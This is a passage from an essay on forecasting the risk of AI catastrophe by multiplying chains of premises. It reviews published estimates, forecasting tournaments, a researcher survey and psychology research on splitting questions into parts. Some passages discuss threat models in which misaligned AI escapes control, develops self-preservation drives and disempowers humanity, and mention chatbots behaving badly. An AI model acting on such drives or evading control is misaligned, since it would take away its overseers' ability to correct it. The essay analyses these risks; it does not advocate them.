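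His 70 percent figures for these two escapes affect the result most. Together they imply that if somebody builds superintelligent agents, the chance that the agents are misaligned is only 9 percent. Lowering both figures to 30 percent raises that chance to 49 percent and the final risk to 14 percent.

For the first figure, he argues that developers reward AI for behavior people like, and that the resulting models are mostly friendly. For the second, he expects researchers to experiment on weaker systems and use them to help make stronger ones safe. The second figure is harder to defend because it applies only if ordinary training has failed. A likely reason for that failure is that alignment is hard, which would also make the better methods less likely to work.

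He revised the last figure after publication. At first he gave AI a 30 percent chance of being unable to win, because he thought an advanced model could run only in a data center. When he learned that a personal computer might soon be enough, he lowered that chance to 20 percent, which raised his final risk estimate from 2.3 to 2.6 percent.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that he does not commit the multiple-stage fallacy, because his probabilities are conditional. He adds that a candidate who had passed the first three of Silver's stages would very probably have passed the rest, whereas AI agents would not be certain to win even if they were misaligned and there had been no near misses.

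He also admits that several people he respects give much higher figures, from about 10 percent to a third. He replies that someone who is uncertain about every stage would still get a low total, since assigning 50 percent to each of the five stages gives a risk of about 3 percent.

### Harms's reply

In a 2026 reply, Max Harms, who works on alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, objects to choosing each stage's probability from a general feeling of uncertainty. Suppose someone divides the next hundred years with superintelligent AI into a hundred stages, one for each year. They know nothing in particular about 2093, so they give humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving it, and do the same for every other year. Since 0.99^100 is about 37 percent, they conclude that AI has a 63 percent chance of killing everyone.

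The multiplication is correct, but the 99 percent for 2093 does not take into account that people would by then have lived with superintelligent AI for 67 years, which would be good evidence that it was safe. If the yearly risk started at 1 percent and halved every ten years, the total risk for the century would be 18 percent.

In this example, vague doubts make the estimated risk too high, whereas Harms thinks they make it too low in Bentham's Bulldog's chain. A vague doubt at every stage lowers the probability of whichever outcome requires all the stages. This point is a good answer to the argument that uses 50 percent for every stage, but a weaker objection to the five figures in the table, because Bentham's Bulldog gives specific reasons for them.

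Harms disputes some of those reasons. He thinks today's AI looks friendly mostly because it is too weak to do much harm, and he points to several chatbots that have behaved badly anyway. He also says that training on human approval teaches AI to tell people what they want to hear, so an AI trained this way by slaveholders would have learned to argue for slavery. A reader persuaded by this might lower the chance that ordinary training is enough from 70 to 30 percent, which would raise the final risk to 6 percent.

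The list omits other routes to catastrophe. Even if nearly all AI systems were aligned, one hostile system with a sufficiently destructive weapon could hold humanity hostage. People might also lose control gradually as they gave up more and more to keep pace with AI.

Harms also objects to counting a worldwide ban on AI as a reason for a low estimate, because he thinks people should be working for a ban. A forecast should include the chance that people stop in time, as the 2.6 percent does, but that figure doesn't measure how dangerous it would be to carry on. Leaving out the first and fourth escapes, which both include bans, gives a risk of 7.2 percent on Bentham's Bulldog's own figures.

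### A chain with three corrections

In June 2025 another blogger put the risk of AI catastrophe by 2040 at 2.76 percent. He had just debated the subject with Liron Shapira, who puts the risk at about 50 percent, and he used Shapira's list of eleven claims that might undermine the case for catastrophe. For example, he gave a 15 percent chance that AI better than people at all important mental tasks will not arrive by 2040, and a 50 percent chance that the most powerful AI will not try to take over. A flowchart combined his answers into a risk of 30.6 percent.

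He then lowered this figure for three reasons. People have predicted the end of humanity many times and have always been wrong, so he multiplied by 0.75. Superforecasters mostly think the risk is very small, so he multiplied by 0.2. AI developers and government officials are pressing ahead, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected to die, so he multiplied by 0.6. Together these factors reduce his estimate about elevenfold.

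He called these numbers Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how likely a piece of evidence is if a claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. A factor of 0.2 means that superforecasters would be a fifth as likely to dismiss the danger if a catastrophe were coming as if it were not. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by this factor, but he multiplied the probability. The correct calculation is:

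0.306 / 0.694 = 0.44

0.44 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.040

0.040 / 1.040 = 3.8%

The difference between 2.76 and 3.8 percent is small because the probabilities are low. If the flowchart had given 90 percent, his method would have produced 8.1 percent instead of the correct 45 percent. Multiplying probabilities also caps the answer at 9 percent, even if the chain makes catastrophe certain. And a factor above 1 can produce a probability above 100 percent. Evidence with a factor of 4, for example, would turn 30.6 percent into 122 percent.

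The factors may also count the same evidence twice. If superforecasters dismiss the danger partly because earlier predictions of doom failed, the factor of 0.2 already reflects some of the evidence behind the 0.75. Dropping the 0.75 raises the answer to 5 percent, while dropping the 0.2 instead raises it to 17 percent, so the answer depends heavily on how much weight the superforecasters' opinion deserves.

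### Where the sceptics and the worried disagree

For that opinion, the blogger relied on a study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It brought together 22 people in two groups, a sceptical one made up mainly of superforecasters and one of experts in the field who were concerned about AI risk. After weeks of discussion, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12 percent among the sceptics and 20 percent among the concerned group.

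The institute had chosen the first group because they were sceptical, so their 0.12 percent does not represent superforecasters in general. The panel that worked through Carlsmith's premises estimated a 1 percent risk over a period 30 years shorter, though it used a broader definition of catastrophe. If the panel is more typical, a factor of 0.2 is too low.

The definition explains part of the gap between the two groups. The study counted only human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI holds all the power and a billion people live comfortably would not count, although it would satisfy Carlsmith's premise 5. One participant later said that many of the sceptics expected AI to be enormously important but doubted that it would kill everyone. He put the probability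 of doom, including a permanent loss of human control, at 20 to 30 percent, and the probability of extinction at below 5 percent.

The groups' estimates had differed 170-fold, but they came much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms from AI: extinction, a major fall in population, or very low well-being. The sceptics gave 30 percent and the concerned group 40 percent. The new question changed both the date and the definition, so it is unclear which mattered more. The Good Judgment panel's answers suggest that dates matter a good deal. If artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, the panel sees a 6 percent chance that it escapes control and causes an existential catastrophe by 2200.

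The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best they found would be expected to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about 1 point. So most of their disagreement must concern later events, or general views about how well societies cope with danger, which a few years of news would hardly change.

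Expecting slower AI progress doesn't seem to be the main reason for scepticism either. The panel gave an 80 percent chance that AI of the kind in Carlsmith's premise 1 will be possible by 2070. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters also expect AI to beat their own accuracy on a forecasting test by 2028, two years earlier than experts do and five years earlier than the public does. Forecasting is a narrow skill, and many superforecasters doubt that the milestone would mean much, but they still take AI progress seriously. Their doubts about catastrophe begin around premise 4, which requires that someone fail to stop the AI.

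### What AI researchers think

AI researchers seem to disagree about earlier premises. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people in academic research, industry and AI safety, and found two clusters of beliefs. People in one cluster see AI as a tool that users can control, and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can switch off any that misbehave. People in the other see advanced AI as an agent that will develop drives to preserve itself and gain control. Someone in the first cluster would probably reject Carlsmith's argument at premise 3 or earlier, before the premises that superforecasters doubt most.

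| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers (average, 1 to 5) | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
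| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

The last two rows add up to 120 percent, so at least a fifth of the respondents agree with both statements. Someone who thinks the risk is 2 percent, for example, can consistently believe that Yudkowsky exaggerates it and still want researchers to work on it.

Field also found that the least concerned people knew the least about AI safety. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of, or had only heard of, instrumental convergence, the idea that AI with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. Field takes the link between knowledge and concern as a sign that better communication would help. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so the link doesn't show that learning the arguments would make others more worried.

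The sample is also small and probably not representative. Only about one in ten of those invited took part, and most of the safety researchers, who made up 9 percent of the sample, came from a single fellowship program. The survey measured agreement rather than probabilities. For probability estimates, Field cites an earlier and much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40 percent of respondents saw more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI. Estimates by well-known researchers range from practically zero (Yann LeCun) to 99 percent (Roman Yampolskiy).

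## Does splitting a question into steps make forecasts more accurate?

We can't yet use estimates of AI catastrophe to test whether multiplying probabilities along a chain works better than guessing the total, because nobody knows the right total. Psychologists have tested parts of the method on problems with known answers and on sets of judgments that cannot all be right. Splitting a question improved people's judgments on some problems and made them worse on others.

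### Overrating a combination

People tend to overestimate the chance that a series of events will all happen when they judge it as a whole. For *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a combination of several. Their choices suggested that their estimates for the combination stayed too close to the probabilities of the separate events. As a result, they overestimated the chance that every event would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. For example, seven independent events at 90 percent each will all happen only 48 percent of the time, while at least one of seven independent events at 10 percent each will happen 52 percent of the time.

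Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found a more basic mistake in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described Linda to 142 undergraduates as 31, outspoken and very bright, and said she had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They then asked whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, which can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy, and Yudkowsky thinks some people have learned to overcorrect for it.

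Experts also judged combinations of events to be more likely than one of the events alone. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 practising physicians to rank a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, an average of 91 percent ranked an unlikely symptom below the combination of that symptom and a typical one. In July 1982 they also questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14 percent. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47 percent, more than three times as high, even though their scenario included the suspension.

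Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together, so a high conditional probability raises their estimate for the pair. Someone who multiplies uses the same conditional probability, but also has to estimate how likely the cause is.

Critics say that many people misread the question. Next to "bank teller and feminist", "bank teller" could seem to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, and a student might take "probable" to mean something like "plausible". Tversky and Kahneman had tried to rule out both readings. When they asked 119 students to rate each statement on a scale, which gives no reason to read "bank teller" so narrowly, 82 percent still rated the combination higher. Of 62 physicians, 60 said they had understood that a patient with one listed symptom might have others. In another version,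 which didn't mention probability, 125 students bet real money on sequences of die rolls, and 65 percent picked a sequence that contained a shorter, and therefore more likely, one.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that people go wrong with the probabilities of single events but do much better with frequencies. The mistake does become much rarer when people are asked for numbers of people instead. Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* that frequency judgments have large biases of their own. Both sides' evidence is compatible with the advice to picture 1,000 futures and count them, which helps but doesn't guarantee a good answer.

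Multiplying prevents this mistake whatever its cause, because a product of probabilities can't be larger than any of its factors. That is an advantage over judging a detailed story by how convincing it sounds. But the product may still be far from the truth, since the factors may be too low.

### How the list is divided

Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied the effect of changing the branches. Their trees divided the reasons a car might fail to start into branches such as the ignition system, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". People imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

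Some people saw a tree with several branches missing. If the missing branches would have received 40 of the 100 cases, "all other problems" should have gained 40. But people mostly overlooked what was missing, so they added far too few cases to that category. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

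*Fault Trees* also found that people judged a cause more important when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. Adding detail without changing the branches had only small effects.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people give probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Each description has a certain support, roughly the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against its alternative A is:

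P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Suppose "a recession next year" has a support of 2 and "no recession" has 8, so the judged probability of a recession is 2/10, or 20 percent. Someone then breaks the recession down into one caused by a housing crash, by an oil shock or by anything else, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking. If the three have supports of 1.5, 1.5 and 1, their total is 4, and the judged probability of a recession rises to 4/12, or 33 percent. Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. If a list of reasons to expect growth raised the support for "no recession" from 8 to 14, the judged probability of a recession would fall from 20 percent to 2/16, or 12.5 percent.

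In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) found the effect in doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors divided 100 percent among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last an average of 50 percent. The other half saw a list that also included appendicitis and two other conditions, which "none of the above" covered on the short list. They gave these three conditions and "none of the above" 69 percent together. Doctors gave gastroenteritis 31 percent on the short list and 16 percent on the long one.

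In another experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes for a man who had had a heart attack: death in hospital, death within a year, survival for one to ten years, or survival for longer. The average estimates were 14, 26, 55 and 69 percent, which add up to 164 percent even though exactly one of the outcomes must happen.

People might take a question about a particular outcome as a hint that it is likely. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. A random digit gives no such hint, but the estimates for the digits still added up to more than 100 percent.

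A list of routes to catastrophe unpacks the description of catastrophe, so support theory predicts that people who consider ten routes one by one will arrive at a higher total probability than people who consider catastrophe as a whole. A list of required steps can have the opposite effect because it unpacks the ways the outcome could fail to happen, such as research stopping, nobody building the AI, or people correcting it. Suppose five steps each have a 10 percent chance of failing, given that the earlier ones succeeded. The probability that all five succeed is then 59 percent. If thinking about each failure separately raises its judged probability to 15 percent, the product falls to 44 percent.

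This goes somewhat beyond the experiments, in which people mostly judged rival possibilities instead of a series of steps. Redelmeier and colleagues also found that the excess vanished when there were only two possibilities. Among 149 medical students, those asked whether the heart patient would survive his hospital stay gave an average of 78 percent, and those asked whether he would die gave 21 percent, for a total of 99 percent. A premise that is either true or false also has only two possibilities, so just asking about it need not distort the answer. Distortion is more likely when a list describes failure in detail and leaves success vague. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail, so someone who lists the ways a premise could fail should also list the ways it could come true.

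### Splitting quantities

The experiments so far show that splitting a question changes people's answers. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested whether splitting makes the answers more accurate. They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and randomly assigned them to estimate quantities either directly or by estimating several parts and multiplying them. An error of 2 in the table means the typical estimate was double or half the right answer.

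| Quantity | Right answer | Error, direct | Error, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Auto accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
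| Circumference of a half-dollar coin in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |

Splitting the question made estimates more accurate for five of the six large numbers and less accurate for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large numbers as about 20-fold, but they got this figure by subtracting one error from the other. Dividing the errors gives a still large median improvement of about fourfold.

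They had expected this pattern. Few people have any feel for a number like 24 million accidents, so replacing it with more familiar numbers can help a great deal. But the parts have to be easier to estimate than the whole. In the question about Argentine immigrants they weren't, because people disagreed about each part as much as about the answer. The median estimate of one part, the population of the United States, was off by a factor of two.

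An earlier study, which MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed, had similar results. Splitting reduced the typical error from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3 on six large and uncertain quantities, but increased it from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 on five quantities that were smaller and better known. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (2016), a later checklist that Armstrong helped to write, gives a more modest average error reduction of 35 percent, based on nine comparisons.

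Splitting also made people slightly less confident. In the 1994 experiment, people who estimated directly thought that 39 percent of their answers were within a tenth of the truth, but only 11 percent were. People who estimated in parts thought 33 percent of theirs were, and 9 percent were. Splitting helped them avoid some enormous errors, but it did not bring more of their answers within a tenth of the truth.

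### Why probabilities are different

These results only partly apply to a chain of premises. A guess at the number of accidents can be 93 times too low, but a probability of 0.5 for a premise can be too low by at most a factor of two. Splitting quantities works best when it replaces a number nobody can picture, whereas most people can picture a 10 percent chance.

Very small probabilities are an exception. MacGregor and Armstrong mention an American's chance of dying of botulism in the next year, which they put at 1 in 100 million. Few people could guess that directly, so splitting might well help. A 5 or 20 percent risk of AI catastrophe is not that small, and its parts may be no easier to judge than the total.

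The review *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplying is especially sensitive to errors in the same direction, which is the main worry about a chain of AI premises.

Forecasters can avoid some of this trouble by splitting a forecast another way. They list several circumstances, estimate the result in each, and average the results, weighting each by the probability of its circumstance. For example, an electricity company might expect to sell 100 units in a mild winter and 130 in a cold one. If the chance of a cold winter is 0.3, the forecast is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 130, or 109 units. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) examines how the number of circumstances affects the precision of such a forecast.

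The same method works for probabilities, as in the earlier formula for a conclusion that can come true without all its premises. If every conditional probability is 10 percent too low, the result is also 10 percent too low, however many circumstances the forecaster adds. In a chain, the same errors compound with each added premise, so evidence that conditioning on circumstances improves forecasts would be weak evidence for multiplying long chains.

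### How skilled forecasters split questions

Philip Tetlock, who has studied superforecasters for years, recommends splitting questions. Good Judgment's version of his advice, *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*, tells forecasters to separate the knowable parts of a problem from the unknowable ones, state their assumptions and make their best guesses. This is partly to catch mistakes early, which is hard to do with a vague forecast.

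His book with the journalist Dan Gardner, extracted in Outlook Business' *Upgrading Your Vision*, illustrates this by estimating how many piano tuners there are in Chicago, a question Fermi liked. The calculation works like the dentist estimate, and a forecaster who knows none of the required figures can still see which guess is the least reliable.

This also splits a quantity into parts, the kind of splitting that did well in the experiments. Superforecasters were chosen for their accuracy, which may come from other habits or abilities, so their records don't isolate the effect of splitting. Good forecasters may also be good at choosing useful parts, in which case advice to split questions would help other people less.

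McCaslin and colleagues built conditional trees with AI experts for another purpose, to identify earlier events that would change the experts' forecasts. The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023, and its final question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. An expert names an earlier event, then estimates the final probability if the event happens and if it doesn't. McCaslin and colleagues describe the trees as simplified Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others.

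Suppose an expert puts the final risk at 5 percent and the chance of some warning sign by 2030 at 20 percent. If the expert would put the risk at 17 percent with the sign and 2 percent without it, the estimates are consistent, because 0.2 × 17 + 0.8 × 2 = 5. The tree counts catastrophes both with and without the warning sign, whereas a chain would count only those with it.

The trees identify questions whose answers would change the expert's estimate, but the new estimate could be wrong. The expert in the example may be wrong about the 17 percent, and seeing the warning sign in 2030 would not reveal the mistake. McCaslin and colleagues have since put the final question and four of the most informative earlier ones on Metaculus, where anyone can forecast them separately and in conditional pairs. Forecasters will get some feedback from the earlier questions long before 2100.

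### The 2022 tournament

Some forecasts about AI can already be checked against outcomes. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts predicted threats to humanity and related developments. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the organisers scored the forecasts on them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

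Both groups had underestimated AI. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities they assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
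| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The tournament did not ask anyone to multiply these forecasts. Multiplying the superforecasters' four numbers gives 0.003 percent, or about 1 in 32,000, and multiplying the experts' gives 0.2 percent, yet all four results came true. Better language models improve every score, so the results were not independent, and the joint probability implied by the superforecasters' numbers could have been as high as 2.3 percent. Even that would have been a poor forecast, because all four estimates were too low.

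Forecasters overestimated progress in green technology, so they do not underestimate technology in general. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million respectively. Raising every estimate in a chain to correct for the mistakes about AI would have made these forecasts worse.

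Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, a much larger gain than choosing experts over superforecasters.

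In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had close to zero correlation with their views about long-term risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion also changed neither group's views much, and the experts remained more pessimistic about AI. So the superforecasters' misses on AI benchmarks are a reason to distrust low numbers for premises about how fast AI will improve, but they are weak evidence about premises on whether people will keep control of it. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters thought 1 percent likely and experts 9 percent.

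### Testing whole chains

No study has scored long chains of premises about events decades away. Researchers could score chains with deadlines a few years off, but they could rarely test the later premises, which are the hardest to estimate. The seventh premise in the earlier example can be scored only if the first six turn out to be true. If researchers collected 1,000 chains with the same probabilities, and those probabilities were right, they could score the first premise 1,000 times but the seventh only about 96 times.

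Scoring only the final product avoids this problem. A researcher could ask one group to estimate the probability of each conclusion directly and another to multiply probabilities along a chain of premises, then compare both sets of estimates with what happened. This would work only if each conclusion required every premise in its chain. Otherwise, the second group would be estimating the probability of something else.

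Language models make it easier to test whether forecasts are consistent. A person who has just estimated two premises will remember the numbers when asked about both together, but a researcher can put each question to a model in a separate conversation. If the model gives A a probability of 0.4, B given A 0.5, and both together 0.3, at least one answer is wrong, because the first two multiply to 0.2. A model could pass this test and still forecast badly, since 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2 are consistent even if A is nearly certain. Some automated forecasting systems already split questions into parts, but they also combine several forecasts and have models criticise one another's work, so one cannot tell from a good overall score how much the splitting contributed.

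## Should a small product change what anyone does?

A 2 percent risk of catastrophe may be far from negligible, because that also depends on how much harm the catastrophe would do and how much money and effort it would take to reduce the risk. Airline pilots practice for engine failure, although jet engines fail only about once in 400,000 hours of flight, according to *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an essay on everyday precautions. Most pilots will probably never need the training, but hardly anyone considers it a waste.

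Expected loss, the usual way to combine probability and harm, is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Bentham's Bulldog's five-stage chain gave a 2.6 percent chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. If that catastrophe killed all 8 billion people alive, the expected loss would be 0.026 × 8 billion, or about 210 million deaths. This figure is an average over possible futures, and in most of them the catastrophe doesn't happen.

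Bentham's Bulldog considers himself a rosy optimist among people who have studied the subject, but he still calls the situation "very dire". He thinks his readers are much more likely to die from misaligned AI than in a car accident. Road crashes cause a little over 1 percent of deaths in the United States, so the comparison holds only if AI kills people in most of the cases that his 2.6 percent covers. His low figure does change what he recommends. He wants many more people to work on alignment, while Yudkowsky and Soares, who are nearly certain of disaster, see little hope in anything except a ban.

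### Does the action help?

A large expected loss doesn't by itself justify any particular action. Justifying an action also requires the premise that it would make the loss less likely, and an estimate of how much. A town under a volcano may face a 10 percent chance of an eruption, but building a wall won't help if the lava would flow over it.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill think $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. Thorstad quotes this figure in *The nontrivial probability gambit* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism. With 8 billion lives at stake, a 1 in 100,000 chance amounts to 80,000 expected lives saved, at $12,500 each. If the risk starts at 2.6 percent, the spending removes 1/2,600 of it. The table assumes that it would remove the same share of a larger or smaller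 risk.

| Risk of extinction | Chance that $1 billion prevents it | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 52,000 | 154,000 | $6,500 |
| 2.6% | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.5% | 1 in 520,000 | 15,400 | $65,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 2.6 trillion | 0.003 | $325 billion |

American transport regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so by their standard the spending is a bargain at a probability of 0.5 percent. The best health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, and by that standard the spending is expensive even at 5 percent. At one in a billion, it isn't worthwhile by either standard. These comparisons leave out future generations, and counting their lives would make the spending look much better.

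Nobody has measured what share of the risk the money removes, so that number is the weakest one here. It might even be negative, since people who work on AI safety say that some of one another's projects make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose a project has a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected benefit is then a fifth of what it would be if the project were sure to help, and the cost per expected life saved is five times as high.

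It also matters which precautions are already built into the risk estimate. A commenter on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of an asteroid. If people were sure to deflect any large asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of extinction from one would be close to zero, but that would be a terrible reason to stop preparing to deflect one. Similarly, the 2.6 percent already allows for better alignment research and a response to near misses, so it isn't a reason to think this work is unnecessary.

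### How far can anyone trust a very small product?

Suppose a reader's chain gives a 0.1 percent risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the risk if the argument behind it is sound. The argument may contain a mistake, and the total has to include that case:

P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

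If the reader is 95 percent sure of the argument, which puts the risk at 0.1 percent, and would otherwise put the risk at 5 percent, the total is 0.95 × 0.1 percent + 0.05 × 5 percent, or about 0.35 percent. More than 70 percent of that total comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three kinds. The background theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about heat from radioactive decay. The model may leave something out. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored how one form of lithium would react. Or the calculation may contain a mistake. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one program used imperial units and another was written for metric ones. An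 argument is sound only if it avoids all three kinds of failure, so the probabilities of avoiding each must be multiplied together. If they are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.98, the argument has about a 95 percent chance of being sound. That may be too high for chains about AI, since several published ones contain arithmetic errors.

The correction matters most when the original estimate is tiny. Before physicists opened a particle collider at Brookhaven, on Long Island, one safety analysis put the chance that it would create a planet-destroying form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3 percent, more than a million times that bound. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who had studied the safety of the Large Hadron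 Collider spoke of a probability below 10^−40, a figure that no human argument is reliable enough to support.

A flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean that a disaster is likely, however. The Brookhaven collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed that the argument for its safety relied on the Earth having survived so far, which anyone alive to make the argument would observe whatever the risk. They corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

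The least certain number behind the 0.35 percent total is therefore the 5 percent risk if the argument is wrong. Changing it to 0.5 percent lowers the total to 0.12 percent, and changing it to 20 percent raises the total to 1.1 percent. A reader could start from the risk they believed in before seeing the chain. If they have already averaged over their uncertainty about a premise, their chance that the argument is wrong should include only mistakes the average doesn't cover, to avoid counting the same doubt twice.

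Doubts about the argument barely affect a product of 5 percent. With the same 95 percent trust in the argument, the total stays between 4.75 and 5.75 percent if the risk is anywhere from 0 to 20 percent when the argument is flawed. Such doubts could also lower a high estimate. Someone who calculates a 99 percent chance of doom has to allow for mistakes too, and correcting nearly any of them would lower the number.

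A second argument that reaches 0.1 percent by a different route would help a lot. If each argument independently has a 5 percent chance of being flawed, there is only a 1 in 400 chance that both are, and the total falls to 0.11 percent. Independence is hard to achieve when the same person writes both arguments, because they bring the same outlook to each.

### Pascal's mugging

Ord and colleagues argue that a tiny chance of error can matter this much without forbidding almost everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but they see no plausible way for it to do so. Holding on to the pencil is therefore just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two possibilities cancel.

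A harder version of the problem is called Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it worth believing in God. Yudkowsky coined the term in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to kill a number of people too large to write out with all the atoms in the universe. He is almost certainly lying, but he can name bigger numbers much faster than his story loses credibility, so the expected loss from refusing seems enormous.

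*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story with numbers. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will deliver magical rewards. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected gain is 100 days minus the one Pascal gives up, so he hands over the wallet. Most people would keep theirs, which suggests that something goes wrong when tiny probabilities are multiplied by unlimited stakes. Philosophers haven't agreed on what goes wrong, and Yudkowsky wrote that he had no satisfactory answer either.

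None of this is a reason to ignore a 5 percent risk. Patients reasonably take a 5 percent chance of dying in an operation seriously. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people in AI safety, when asked how likely human extinction is in the next decade, gave answers like 10, 20 or 50 percent. None of them defended their work by multiplying a one-in-a-sextillion chance by the size of the future.

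A risk of 0.5 percent, or 1 in 200, is also well within the range of ordinary prudence. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* proposes one in a million as a cautious limit above which the Pascalian objection shouldn't arise. Thorstad lists thresholds below which various thinkers would ignore a probability, all of them lower than 1 in 200: about 1 in 100,000 for the Marquis de Condorcet, one in a million for the mathematician Émile Borel, and 5 in 10 quadrillion for the philosopher Bradley Monton.

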